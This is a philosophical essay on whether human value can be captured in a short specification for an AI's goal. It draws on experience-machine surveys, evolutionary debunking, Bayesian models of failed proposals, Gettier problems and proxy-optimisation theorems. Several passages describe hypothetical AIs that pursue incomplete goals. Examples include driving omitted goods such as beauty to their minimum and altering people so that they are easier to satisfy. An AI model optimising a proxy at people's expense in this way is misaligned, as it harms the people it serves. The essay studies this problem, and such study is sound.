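In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described an experience machine that can give people any experiences they like. While connected, they believe that everything is really happening. He expected his readers to refuse a lifetime in the machine, which would mean that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, suspected that readers were reacting to the prospect of a drastic change. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, because someone connected you to an experience machine by mistake. You can return to your real life, or stay and have the conversation wiped from your memory.

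De Brigard put the choice to 72 American undergraduates, and varied what he told them about their real lives:

| Real life outside the machine | Stay connected | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 46% | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

In the Monaco version, leaving would give people contact with reality and, presumably, a more pleasant life, yet half chose to stay. Neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains this. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. If that bias also made Nozick's readers refuse the machine, their refusal is weaker evidence for the value of reality than he thought. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that risk aversion may also influence the choice, and that users of virtual worlds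 such as Second Life find meaning there.

The reversal also changed what happens to people's relationships. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) credits De Brigard with removing the common worry that entering the machine means abandoning people who depend on you. But in his version, leaving the machine means losing everyone you have ever known. Smith (2011) criticised the experiments for this, and for their small samples and missing details about procedure. Smith's own experiments suggested that the difference in relationships could make status quo bias look larger than it is.

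That criticism helps the pluralist more than it might seem to. People who stay because they don't want to lose their friends care about those particular people, and equally pleasant new friends wouldn't satisfy them, so their choice isn't simply bias. This resembles the complaint that Goertzel's list left out the preservation of what already exists.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) agrees that Nozick's story produces biased answers, but thinks the reversed versions do too. He ran several experiments to build a fairer version. About 84% of participants who read Nozick's version rejected the machine. In Weijers's replacement, a stranger had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither option was simply the status quo. When participants judged which option was better for the stranger himself, a narrow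 majority chose the machine.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) varied the technology in Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. About three in ten of their participants would connect to a machine, but just over half would take a pill with similar effects, and about nine in ten would take a pill that improved their general functioning. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine is therefore an objection to the technology.

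The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses an objection to this line of research, that philosophers' trained judgements deserve more weight than those of untrained participants. But a hedonist is unlikely to accept this, since the dispute is about whether philosophers' intuitions are reliable.

These experiments make it hard to treat Nozick's original story as a decisive argument against hedonism, but they don't suggest that people care only about pleasure. In the first version of De Brigard's story, more than half gave up a familiar life for an unknown real one, and a few chose prison. In Weijers' version, a large minority still thought reality was better for the stranger. An AI that maximised pleasure would sacrifice something these people seem to want for its own sake.

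### Debunking the intuitions

A more general way to discredit such intuitions is to explain where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You discover that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values without tracking moral truth.

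Some of these arguments are global and target all moral beliefs at once, while others are local and target a particular group. Dale and Saad mention attempts to debunk egoism, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. A hedonist needs a local argument that is broad enough to remove freedom, friendship and knowledge from the list of intrinsic goods but still leaves pleasure on it.

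Yudkowsky's account of how evolution gave people a thousand separate desires implies that people would have those desires whether or not the things they desire were good. Human ancestors who loved their siblings left more copies of their genes, and would have done so even if love had no value. Evolution is the best explanation of why human wants are complicated, but it also gives a monist some reason to doubt that those wants reveal many separate goods.

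The pluralist can reply that the same evolutionary history also explains why we value pleasure, since an animal indifferent to pleasure and pain wouldn't have lasted long. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that friendship is good, it should also discredit the belief that pleasure is good. Sinhababu answers that we evolved the ability to notice accurately what our experiences are like, because animals that got this wrong would have misjudged their surroundings. He thinks the belief that pleasure is good came as a by-product of that ability. This is a good answer, but only if goodness is part of what pleasure is like, which Carlsmith disputes.

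It is also hard to limit debunking to the values we want to give up. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that rightly gives up a bias against animals after learning that the bias came from human tribalism, then stops treating friends and family as important for the same reason. Some philosophers argue that debunking arguments would also undermine beliefs outside morality, and that this is a reason to reject them. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial, but add that even an unsound one can reasonably lower people's confidence in a value without making them certain that the value is mistaken.

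### What people value and what is valuable

All these arguments treat intuitions as evidence, possibly bad evidence, about something else. Whether the arguments threaten the complexity-of-value thesis depends on which version is meant. The thesis could be that what people in fact value is complex, or that what is really valuable is complex. If hedonism is true, the second version is doubtful, but the first can still be true, because people would still want freedom and friendship even if they were wrong to think them good in themselves.

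Dale and Saad draw a related distinction between psychological and normative targets for AI. A psychological target is something like human preferences, either actual or fully informed, while a normative target is something like whatever is truly good. They warn against assuming that the two coincide, since some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record suggests that an AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

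The argument from failed proposals starts with the psychological version. Its second step is that each proposal leaves out something people value for its own sake, and Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that pleasure isn't the only thing "we value". People's horror at the blissful bodies on the ground is quite good evidence of what they value. A reaction can show what someone cares about without being correct, unless it comes from a passing bias that the person would disown.

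The two versions differ at the fourth step, the claim that the outcome is unacceptable. If this means that people would hate the outcome, a hedonist can agree and still think that people are wrong. If it means that the outcome would really be bad, critics also need the claim that the lost goods are valuable, and they have to answer Sinhababu. Proving the first claim does not prove the second. The first would probably be enough for most people who worry about AI, because they don't want a future that nearly everyone would reject, whatever the correct moral theory is.

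Reflection could make the versions agree again. If the target is what people would want after hearing all the arguments, and Sinhababu's argument is sound, perhaps they would want only pleasure. Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments can affect a psychological target in this way. But Sinhababu expects hedonism to keep feeling wrong even to hedonists, as an optical illusion keeps looking the same after we learn the truth. So people might come to believe in hedonism without wanting what it recommends.

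Suppose now that the thesis does concern what is really valuable, and that hedonism is more likely true than not. That still might not justify making pleasure an AI's only goal. Give hedonism a probability of 60% and pluralism 40%, and let an AI choose between two futures, with these invented values:

| | Value if hedonism is true | Value if pluralism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but blissful minds | 100 | 5 |
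| Very happy, free people with friends | 80 | 90 |

The expected value of the first future is $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 5 = 62$, and the expected value of the second is $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 90 = 84$. The second future scores higher, although the more probable theory ranks the first higher, because the first is nearly worthless if that theory is false. Dale and Saad note that calculations like this need a common scale for rival theories, and that nobody has supplied a satisfactory one. One alternative is to follow the theory one finds most credible, but that ignores how much is at stake if it is wrong. On the expected-value approach, the AI's goal must include the pluralist's goods as well as the hedonist's, so it loses the brevity that made hedonism attractive. Yudkowsky's wording gives him a similar defence, since a short goal counts against his thesis only if people can reliably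 know it is the right one.

### The length of a definition of pleasure

Even if hedonism were true and everyone knew it, human value could still lack a short description if pleasure took a great deal of information to define. Nelson insists that any serious theory of welfare must describe what it calls good in non-evaluative terms. In Nelson's version of hedonism, all pleasures share a common feeling, and the size of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. Sinhababu also thinks that pleasures have a single quality in common, just as experiences of lemons and of a sunny sky are both bright. He says this quality is hard to describe further without metaphor, except by saying that one feels good.

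That is a short definition for readers who have felt pleasure. An AI would need a way to tell which physical systems feel it and how strongly. The two definitions Muehlhauser and Helm considered, hedonic hotspots and reward signals, led to completely different futures. A programmer could tell the AI to find out what people refer to when they say something feels good, but this would be an indirect specification.

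Sinhababu compares the discovery that goodness is pleasure to the discovery that water is H₂O. The comparison is encouraging for a monist because people could recognize water for thousands of years before learning that its molecules consist of just three atoms. If pleasure is likewise some simple pattern that could occur in brains or machines, a complete specification of value might fit on a page, with a few more lines for weighing pain against pleasure and adding up value across individuals.

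But pleasure may not have a short definition, as water does. If it depends on the detailed wiring of animal brains, its definition could run to millions of bytes. If different pleasures feel good in fundamentally different ways, as the philosopher Fred Feldman suggests, Sinhababu says that each would have its own kind of goodness, and the theory would again need a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more radical doubt, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, about whether pain or pleasure exists at all. Nobody yet has a theory of consciousness good enough to choose between these possibilities, so nobody knows whether "maximise pleasure" is a compact specification.

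## How much a run of failures can prove

Suppose critics have examined ten compact specifications and found a fatal objection to each. Step 5 of the argument from failed proposals concludes that every compact specification anyone could write would fail too. The more likely it is that the ten would have included an adequate specification if one existed, the more strongly their failure supports that conclusion.

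### A simple model

A specification is adequate if a powerful AI that pursued it would achieve enough of the possible value. If the complexity-of-value thesis is true, all ten proposals were bound to fail. If it is false, an adequate compact specification exists, but any particular proposal may still be the wrong one. Let $q$ be the chance that a given proposal is adequate if the thesis is false. If the thesis is false and the proposals are independent, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-q)^n$.

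Someone who starts out undecided gives the thesis a probability of 1/2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 (1-q)^n} = \frac{1}{1+(1-q)^n}.$$

If $q$ is 0.1, ten failures raise the probability of the thesis from 0.50 to 0.74. If $q$ is 0.01, they raise it only to 0.53, because ten failures in a row were likely whether or not the thesis was true. Reaching 0.95 would take 28 failures if $q$ is 0.1 and 293 if $q$ is 0.01.

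These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured $q$, and it is hard to see how anyone could. It might be fairly high if the right specification is something thoughtful people tend to come up with, such as "maximise pleasure", or tiny if the specification depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Astronomers tried for about two thousand years before they found a simple law behind the motions of the planets.

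The starting probability of 1/2 is also a choice. From any starting point, ten failures multiply the odds on the thesis by $1/(1-q)^{10}$, which is about 2.9 when $q$ is 0.1. Someone who gave the thesis 10% should then move to 24%. Someone who already gave it 99%, perhaps because of the counting argument, should move to 99.6%. The failures are almost irrelevant for someone with Yudkowsky's other beliefs, which fits his decision to present them as a cautionary lesson.

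### Mistaken judges, near-duplicates and hand-picked cases

The figure of 0.74 assumes that the judges never make mistakes, that the ten proposals are independent, and that nobody chose them for their faults. Relaxing these assumptions brings it down quickly:

| Assumptions | Probability of the thesis after ten failures |
|---|---|
| $q$ = 0.1, reliable judges, independent proposals | 0.74 |
| The same, but $q$ = 0.01 | 0.53 |
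| $q$ = 0.1, and judges wrongly reject half of adequate proposals | 0.63 |
| $q$ = 0.1, and the ten are really three independent proposals | 0.58 |
| $q$ = 0.1, with both of these problems | 0.54 |
| Critics picked the examples because they fail | 0.50 |

If judges reject half of the adequate proposals they see, only 5% of proposals are both adequate and recognised as adequate, so 0.95 replaces 0.9 in the formula. A hedonist would say that this is roughly our situation, because hedonism is a good theory that most people can't bring themselves to accept.

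In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003) gives reasons to expect such errors. He points out that most people do badly on simple tests of logic and probability, and that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. He also reports Robert Cummins's argument that nobody can calibrate intuition as people once calibrated Galileo's telescope. We have no independent way to check an intuition about a galaxy full of blissful minds, so the error rate of one half in the table could be far too high or far too low.

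The six failures tabulated earlier are not independent. Three of them, Hibbard's smiles and the two definitions of pleasure, aim at happiness. Goertzel's two lists are stages of one proposal, and the sixth failure is compression progress, so the six count as only three. When $q$ is 0.1, six independent failures would raise the probability of the thesis to 0.65, but three raise it only to 0.58. Another failed version of hedonism would add little evidence, because anyone who rejected the earlier versions would almost certainly reject it too.

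Selection can weaken the evidence even more. If critics look for proposals they can refute and write only about those, they will produce ten refutations whether the thesis is true or false. The chance of seeing ten failures is then 1 either way, so the failures give an undecided person no reason to favor either side, however vivid they are. The same holds for a thousand failures chosen this way.

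Real critics probably fall somewhere in between. Yudkowsky chose Hibbard's proposal because he could quote it, which is a poor way to find the strongest proposal, but he didn't choose it for being wrong. A fairer test would fix the list of proposals before anyone examined them. Muehlhauser and Helm nearly supplied such a list when they named thirteen moral theories they hadn't examined. If someone tested all thirteen and they all failed, the thesis would have a probability of 0.80 under the model with $q$ at 0.1, or less to the extent that the theories resemble each other.

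### The no alternatives argument

Physicists face a related question about theories they can't test. String theory, for example, makes its distinctive predictions at energies far higher than any existing experiment can reach, and some physicists trust it partly because nobody has found another theory that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask whether a failed search for rivals can be evidence for a theory.

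Their model has four ingredients: whether the theory is adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations; how many rival theories could account for the same data; how hard the problem is; and whether scientists have found a rival. Let $y_i$ be the probability that exactly $i$ rivals exist, and $d_j$ the probability that the problem has difficulty level $j$. Let $t_i$ be the chance that the theory is adequate if there are $i$ rivals, and $f_{ij}$ the chance that scientists find none of them at difficulty $j$. Write $A$ for the theory's being adequate and $F$ for the failure to find a rival. If the number of rivals and the difficulty are independent, then

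$$P(A \text{ and } F) - P(A)P(F) = \frac12 \sum_{j}\sum_{i}\sum_{k \neq i} d_j\, y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_{ij} - f_{kj}).$$

Each term compares a situation with $i$ rivals to one with $k$. With fewer rivals, scientists are at least as likely to have the right theory already, and at least as likely to find no other. The two brackets therefore never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. If at least one term is positive, the failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate.

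This applies quite directly to value, with $i$ as the number of adequate compact specifications and $F$ as the fact that nobody has found one. The complexity-of-value thesis is then roughly the claim that $i$ is zero. Dawid and his co-authors also prove that if a piece of evidence becomes less likely as the number of alternatives goes up, learning it lowers the expected number of alternatives. So the failed search supports the thesis. One sceptical reply to their argument, that there may be infinitely many alternatives, doesn't apply here, because only finitely many programs fit on a page.

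But the theorem does not establish how much the failures support the thesis. Dawid and colleagues warn that a failed search also supports a competing explanation, that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and may support it more strongly. To apply this to value with a version of the earlier model, suppose that someone gives the thesis a probability of 50% and splits the other half equally between an adequate specification that is fairly easy to find, with $q$ at 0.1, and one that is hard to find, with $q$ at 0.01. After ten failures, the thesis has a probability of 61%, the easy specification 11% and the hard one 28%, up from 25%. Forty more failures would practically rule out the easy one but leave the hard one at 23%.

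The assumption that difficulty and number are independent looks doubtful for value. If human wants are intricate, adequate short specifications would be scarce, and any that exist would be hard to recognise. The argument doesn't necessarily fail, because *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem that doesn't require independence. But without independence, it is even harder to say how much support the failures provide.

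Physicists have some help in judging how much a failure to find alternatives supports a theory. From the 1980s, particle physicists argued that only the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some particles have mass, could account for their data, and they expected to see its effects at the Large Hadron Collider. When theories from a research programme keep passing new tests, that suggests they had few alternatives, and a physicist can infer the same about the programme's next theory. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that failing to find alternatives significantly supports a theory only if one rigs the initial probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

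Moral philosophy isn't successful in that sense, because it has no list of short theories that people proposed on the basis of a failed search and later confirmed by experiment. Dawid and his co-authors concede that this makes the argument hard to quantify for philosophical theories in general. Even in physics, some doubt that the argument has any force. Van Basshuysen (2015) argues from an empiricist position that the proof begs the question, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence.

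### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to distrust failed searches. In *Exceeding Our Grasp*, he argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory after eliminating every competitor they could think of, while overlooking others that the evidence supported about equally well. Newton's followers, for example, could not have rejected general relativity, because nobody conceived of it for more than two hundred years. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford considers these overlooked alternatives a more serious challenge to belief in scientific theories than the better-known challenges.

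Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all of its competitors. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised the same worry before Stanford, and Konstantinou quotes him asking whether anyone would dare to claim "that no other hypothesis is imaginable". Eliminative inference works well when people can list all the serious possibilities. A mechanic who has checked the battery, the fuel and the starter motor has covered most of the reasons a car won't start.

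Someone who accepts the complexity-of-value thesis because the known proposals have failed is reasoning by elimination. Those proposals come from a few moral traditions and a small number of AI researchers, and most of them are single words or short lists of words for things people already have names for. An adequate specification, if one exists, could instead be a mathematical property of minds or societies that nobody has defined. The failure of "pleasure" and "growth" would then be very weak evidence against it. This is a reason for a small $q$ in the model.

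But if people often fail to conceive of alternatives, as Stanford's history suggests, they presumably also fail to conceive of objections. Hibbard took about four years to notice that his 2008 proposal would lead an AI to alter people so that they were easier to satisfy, even though he had been arguing publicly about such failures since at least 2006. So if someone produced a compact specification and no one could find anything wrong with it, that would be only modest evidence that it was safe to use. On Yudkowsky's wording, a short specification would refute the thesis only if people could reliably know that it was adequate. The possibility of objections that nobody has thought of yet strengthens the claim that people could not reliably identify an adequate short goal, even though unconceived alternatives make it less certain that no such goal exists.

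### Whether new omissions keep appearing

Statistics can help estimate how many goods missing from value proposals nobody has thought of yet. If critics keep naming the same few missing goods, they have probably found most of them, but if nearly every critic names a new one, many more probably remain.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. For omitted goods, the Good–Turing estimate is

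$$\text{chance that the next objection names a new good} \approx \frac{\text{goods named exactly once}}{\text{all namings}}.$$

The reason is that if we remove one objection at random from the collection, the good it names will be missing from the rest only if it came up exactly once. So the share of objections that name such a good is the chance that a randomly chosen critic told us something no other critic did.

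Consider two invented collections of 20 objections, in which each objection names one omitted good. In the first, seven critics name freedom, five friendship, four knowledge and two beauty, while novelty and reputation are named once each. Two goods are named only once, so the estimated chance that the next objection names a new good is 2/20, or 0.10. In the second, three critics name freedom, three name friendship, and the other fourteen each name a good that no one else names, so the estimate is 14/20, or 0.70. Anyone who listed the goods in the second collection would have to expect new objections to add to the list almost immediately.

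Critics who copy each other bias the estimate downwards. Suppose that ten more critics read the second collection and each repeats a different one of the fourteen rare objections. There are now 30 namings but only 4 goods named once, so the estimate drops from 0.70 to 0.13, although nobody has discovered that few goods remain. Essays about AI risk often repeat each other's examples in this way. Philosophers bias the estimate upwards somewhat, because they can't easily publish an objection that somebody else has already made.

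A count of real objections would also need a rule for when two critics mean the same good. "Freedom", "choice" and "autonomy" could be one good or three, and treating them as one would usually lower the estimate. The estimate measures how often new goods will come up, not how many there are. A figure of 0.10 could come from one moderately popular good that critics happen to have missed, or from a thousand goods that hardly anybody mentions.

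New headings do still turn up. Sutton complained that Goertzel had left out the preservation of what already exists, which isn't on Frankena's list either. But even a very high estimate of how many headings are missing would be evidence only about the number of headings. If the list included every good, the estimate could fall to zero, and the definitions of those goods might still be extremely long.

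### The search for a definition of knowledge

Philosophers have run a much longer series of tests on definitions of knowledge. On the traditional definition, someone knows a thing if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. This theory, called justified true belief or JTB, is very short. Here too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, critics were the first to spell out the theory they attacked, and it is largely a fiction that philosophers had accepted it for centuries.

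In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases of justified true belief that don't seem to be knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described a similar case around 770. In his example, thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water and walk towards it. When they get there, they happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that there was water in that place was justified, but it was true only by luck.

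Philosophers tried to repair the definition, and critics answered with new counterexamples. One repair adds that the belief must not rest on a falsehood. But suppose a man sees a lifelike robot dog in a field and believes a dog is there, and a real dog is hidden behind the robot. He infers nothing from a falsehood, because he just trusts his eyes. Other repairs replace justification with a reliable way of forming beliefs, or with a causal link between the belief and the fact. The usual counterexample to these is a driver in a county full of barn façades who happens to look at the only real barn. His eyesight is reliable and the barn causes his belief, but he could easily have been looking at a fake.

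Robert Shope's *The Analysis of Knowing* (1983) records dozens of attempts to define knowledge. Using this catalogue as evidence that no definition will work has the same weaknesses as using a tally of failed goals for an AI to show that human value has no short description. Many of the definitions are small variations on each other, and most of the verdicts against them rest on the same intuition that a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

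Linda Zagzebski's *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) gives a general procedure for refuting any definition of knowledge as true belief plus some further condition that doesn't guarantee truth. Somebody can meet such a condition and still believe something false. The critic starts from a case like that and then changes the circumstances so that the belief is true by luck.

One of her examples is directed at the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who held that knowledge requires faculties that work properly in a suitable environment. Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair, in rather dim light, and believes that her husband is in the living room. Her eyesight is as good as it was on the evenings when she was right, but this time the man is her husband's brother. Her husband is also in the room, sitting on the other side where she can't see him. Her belief is true and meets Plantinga's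 condition, but she doesn't know that her husband is there.

The procedure also works on definitions that nobody had proposed in 1994, because anyone can check whether a new definition meets its stated condition. Zagzebski also lists the ways out. One can require a justification so strong that it guarantees truth, which would mean we know far less than we think. One can accept that lucky beliefs sometimes count as knowledge. Or one can make the absence of luck part of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the procedure doesn't work on this last kind of definition, but that its defenders must then say what kind of luck they mean without using the idea of knowledge.

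Timothy Williamson drew a more radical conclusion, that knowledge can't be analysed at all. He took the failed definitions as a sign that it has no components to list. PhilPapers' *Primitivism about knowledge* describes his influential view that knowledge is a basic mental state, which philosophers should use to explain things like evidence. His conclusion is nearly the opposite of the view that the definitions failed because knowledge is complex.

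Something similar could be true of value. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness is indefinable because it is simple. If he was right, every attempt to define it in other terms would fail, even though goodness isn't complicated. A programmer would still have to describe goodness in terms a machine can work with, and that description might be very long. But we can't tell from a run of failed definitions alone whether the thing people are trying to define has too many parts or none.

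### Weatherson's defence of the simple theory

Weatherson called the endless cycle of definitions and counterexamples the "analysis of knowledge" merry-go-round. Muehlhauser and Helm borrowed the phrase, writing that we seem to be stuck on a "moral theory merry-go-round" as well, to suggest that nobody has yet found a moral theory fit to govern the universe. But Weatherson used it to argue that the original, simple theory of knowledge might have been right.

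He thinks a philosophical theory has to pass four tests. It should agree with most of our intuitions about cases, avoid unacceptable theoretical consequences, use concepts that matter to theory, and be simple. JTB does badly on the first test because of Gettier's cases but may do better than its rivals on the other three. People once thought whales were fish, and they used the word that way. They were still wrong, because the animals that most deserve to be grouped as fish don't include whales. In the same way, we could all be wrong to think the travellers at the mirage don't know there is water.

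Weatherson takes his account of meaning from the philosopher David Lewis. On this account, a word refers to the property that best combines fitting how people use the word with being natural, which roughly means being simple and marking a real division in the world. If natural properties were common, each small change in usage would bring us close to a different one. Weatherson takes the run of failed analyses to suggest that hardly any natural properties lie near our use of "knows". Justified true belief could then be the nearest one, despite its poor fit, and this seems more likely as more of its complicated rivals fail.

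*Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines Weatherson's defence of the view that knowledge is justified true belief and offers a new one, but still concludes that the view is false. Most philosophers of knowledge would agree. *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* describes a strong norm in the field that theories must stay close to people's verdicts on cases. Weatherson observes that in ethics, by contrast, everybody knows that utilitarianism gives unwelcome answers in some cases, but few people treat this as an immediate refutation. He thinks this is the better practice.

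If "good" works as Weatherson thinks "knows" might, it could refer to something simple like pleasure, even though people recoil from many of the consequences. But even if that were true of what is really good, it wouldn't change what people want. Rare errors may also matter more in a theory of value than in a theory of knowledge. Gettier's cases are rare, so a theory of knowledge that gets them wrong is still right about nearly all others. But a powerful optimiser brings about whatever scores highest, however rare it is in ordinary life, and that may be just the kind of case in which the simple theory conflicts with what people want.

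Weatherson also doesn't promise a theory that anyone could write down. He requires only that knowledge be connected somehow to more natural properties, and he allows that the connection might be beyond human comprehension. A short specification of value that was beyond human comprehension wouldn't count against Yudkowsky's thesis, because nobody could reliably know it was the right one.

Weatherson does think some counterexamples deserve more weight than others, and he credits Peter Klein with a model of how they could. Klein suggested that Gettier's cases reveal two unrelated ways of having a justified true belief (JTB). The justification can be connected to the truth, or the two can coincide by accident. If so, JTB isn't a natural property, and the theory that knowledge is JTB loses its main advantage. The cases would then show that the definition lumps two different things together, as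 well as clashing with an intuition. Weatherson adds that few of the examples in Shope's catalogue could do this.

Some of the AI cases arguably bear on how much one has to write to separate the things people care about from the rest. "Anything that functions as a reward signal" covers both a person enjoying a meal and a number going up in a tiny program, and these may have nothing important in common. That makes the example more useful to a defender of the complexity-of-value thesis than another omitted good would be.

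### When a recipe proves more than a tally

Each failed proposal adds some evidence, but less if it duplicates another or if the proposals were chosen selectively. A recipe for counterexamples like Zagzebski's applies to a whole class of proposals, including those nobody has thought of. It doesn't matter how many examples she gives or how she chose them, because they only illustrate the procedure.

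Critics of short lists of goods have something similar in the third-alternative test. Suppose that there are eighteen goods, about as many as Frankena listed, and consider every proposal that names some of them and leaves out the rest. Counting the empty list and the complete one, there are

$$2^{18} = 262{,}144$$

such proposals. Refuting ten of them individually makes no visible difference. But if a critic could show that leaving out freedom is always fatal, this would rule out the 131,072 proposals that don't mention freedom. Eighteen such arguments, one for each good, would rule out everything except the complete list.

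The recipe then no longer works, and the complete list is only eighty words long. To establish the complexity-of-value thesis, critics would need another recipe, one that took any short definition of a good and produced something that met the definition without being good. For friendship, at least, we can see how this might work. If the definition describes how friends behave, an optimiser can supply actors. If it describes how friends feel, an optimiser can produce the feeling with an electrode, and if it describes both, the optimiser can do both. Adding that friends must really care about each other would block the recipe, but only by using a term that needs its own definition, which may be long. Adding to a definition of knowledge that the belief mustn't be true by luck has the same problem.

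No such recipe can work on every short definition, because some short definitions are correct. Diamond is carbon with its atoms arranged in a certain lattice, and an optimiser that fills the universe with carbon arranged that way has filled it with diamond. Zagzebski's recipe works because nearly all definitions of knowledge leave a small gap between the further condition and the truth. A recipe against short definitions of friendship would need a gap that they all share and the definition of diamond lacks. The counterexamples of the actors and the electrode suggest where to look for that gap, but they refute only the definitions they were made for.

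Even a recipe that produced a counterexample to every compact specification would depend on people's verdicts. Each of Zagzebski's cases relies on the judgement that lucky true beliefs aren't knowledge, and somebody who rejects that judgement can reject all of the cases. If critics had such a recipe for value, and the verdict behind it were 90% likely to be correct, the thesis would be at least 90% likely to be true, and nobody would need to count failures. A hedonist would still dispute the 90%, but could no longer object that the critics had chosen easy targets.

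## Whether leaving something out makes a specification fail

A critic who wants to rule out every list that omits freedom has to explain how one missing item leads to a large loss, not just show that freedom matters. People often leave things out of instructions and still get roughly what they wanted, and Yudkowsky's truth condition requires only "enough" of the possible value.

### Boredom, reality and consciousness

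Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile. In a 2009 essay, he imagined removing one item at a time from human values and letting what remained shape the future. Without boredom, the future might be one highly optimised experience replayed forever, and without a wish for contact with reality, everyone might live in experience machines. If consciousness were left out, something might resemble flourishing with nobody to feel it. He thought a single such loss could make the whole future worthless. But he qualified this claim in a line that Carlsmith quotes: "Not every single blow will shatter all value".

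Whether leaving out one good makes a specification fail depends on how the goods combine. Suppose there are eighteen goods, each scored 1 if fully present and 0 if absent. If the value of the future is the sum of the scores, losing one good from a future that has all eighteen leaves 17/18 of the value, or about 94%, but if it is the product, losing one leaves nothing. Consciousness plausibly works like a factor in a product, since friendship and beauty may be worth nothing if nobody experiences them. Reputation looks more like one term in a sum. Boredom is harder to place, because some people would be content to repeat a perfect experience.

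The three examples support the claim that some omissions make a specification fail, at least for readers who share Yudkowsky's verdicts. They are weak evidence about typical omissions, because he chose them to make the point. Katja Grace has also objected that they are rather unusual errors, since each removes something entirely instead of getting it slightly wrong.

The sum in this example is reassuring partly because the value of a missing good can't fall below zero. If a powerful optimiser could push it far below zero to gain a little elsewhere, even the sum could fall drastically.

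### A model with shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this happens. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each of them. An AI receives a goal that includes only $J < L$ of them. Every attribute uses up limited resources and has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The AI keeps changing the world to raise the attributes in its goal.

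If this process settles, every unnamed attribute provably ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a named attribute. That would improve the AI's score, so the process would not have settled.

Leaving something out of a specification doesn't by itself make the result bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where it isn't. There are two goods, $x$ and $y$, with $x + y \le 5$. Neither can fall below zero, and people's utility is $x + 2y$. An AI that maximises only $y$ chooses $y = 5$ and $x = 0$. People would have chosen the same, because a unit of resources adds twice as much utility when it is spent on $y$.

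Another of Neth's examples shows how an omission can hurt. People care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and their utility is $x + y$. Resources limit the two so that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20,$$

which means that each further unit of a good costs twice as much as the one before. The best outcome has equal amounts of both, about 3.32 each. If the goal names only happiness and beauty can't fall below zero, the AI reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to $\log_2 19$, or about 4.25.

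The table adds some variations on this example:

| What the AI maximises | Happiness | Beauty | Total | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness plus beauty | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 100% |
| The same, but happiness counts double | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 97% |
| Happiness, with beauty held at 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 99% |
| Happiness alone, with a floor of 0 for beauty | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 64% |
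| Happiness alone, with a floor of −10 for beauty | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 | Below zero |

Leaving out beauty loses about a third of the value when beauty can't fall below zero. That is a failure if "enough" means 90% of the value, but not if it means 20%. If beauty can fall to −10, meaning surroundings so ugly that people would prefer none at all, the AI gives up ten more units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. Happiness can't exceed $\log_2 20$, about 4.32, so a low enough floor on beauty can make the total arbitrarily bad.

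Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the general condition for this. Suppose that any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then pursuing any incomplete goal will eventually push people's utility below any given level, provided that an attribute the goal leaves out can fall low enough. The condition tends to hold when further gains in an attribute matter less and less, or take more and more resources, as in the table.

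Neth has two complaints about this theorem. The first is that it depends heavily on its condition about floors. If the world starts with happiness and beauty both at 2, for a total of 4, an AI that maximises happiness with a floor of zero leaves people slightly better off, at 4.25. The second is that the condition is too demanding, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible level, and proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

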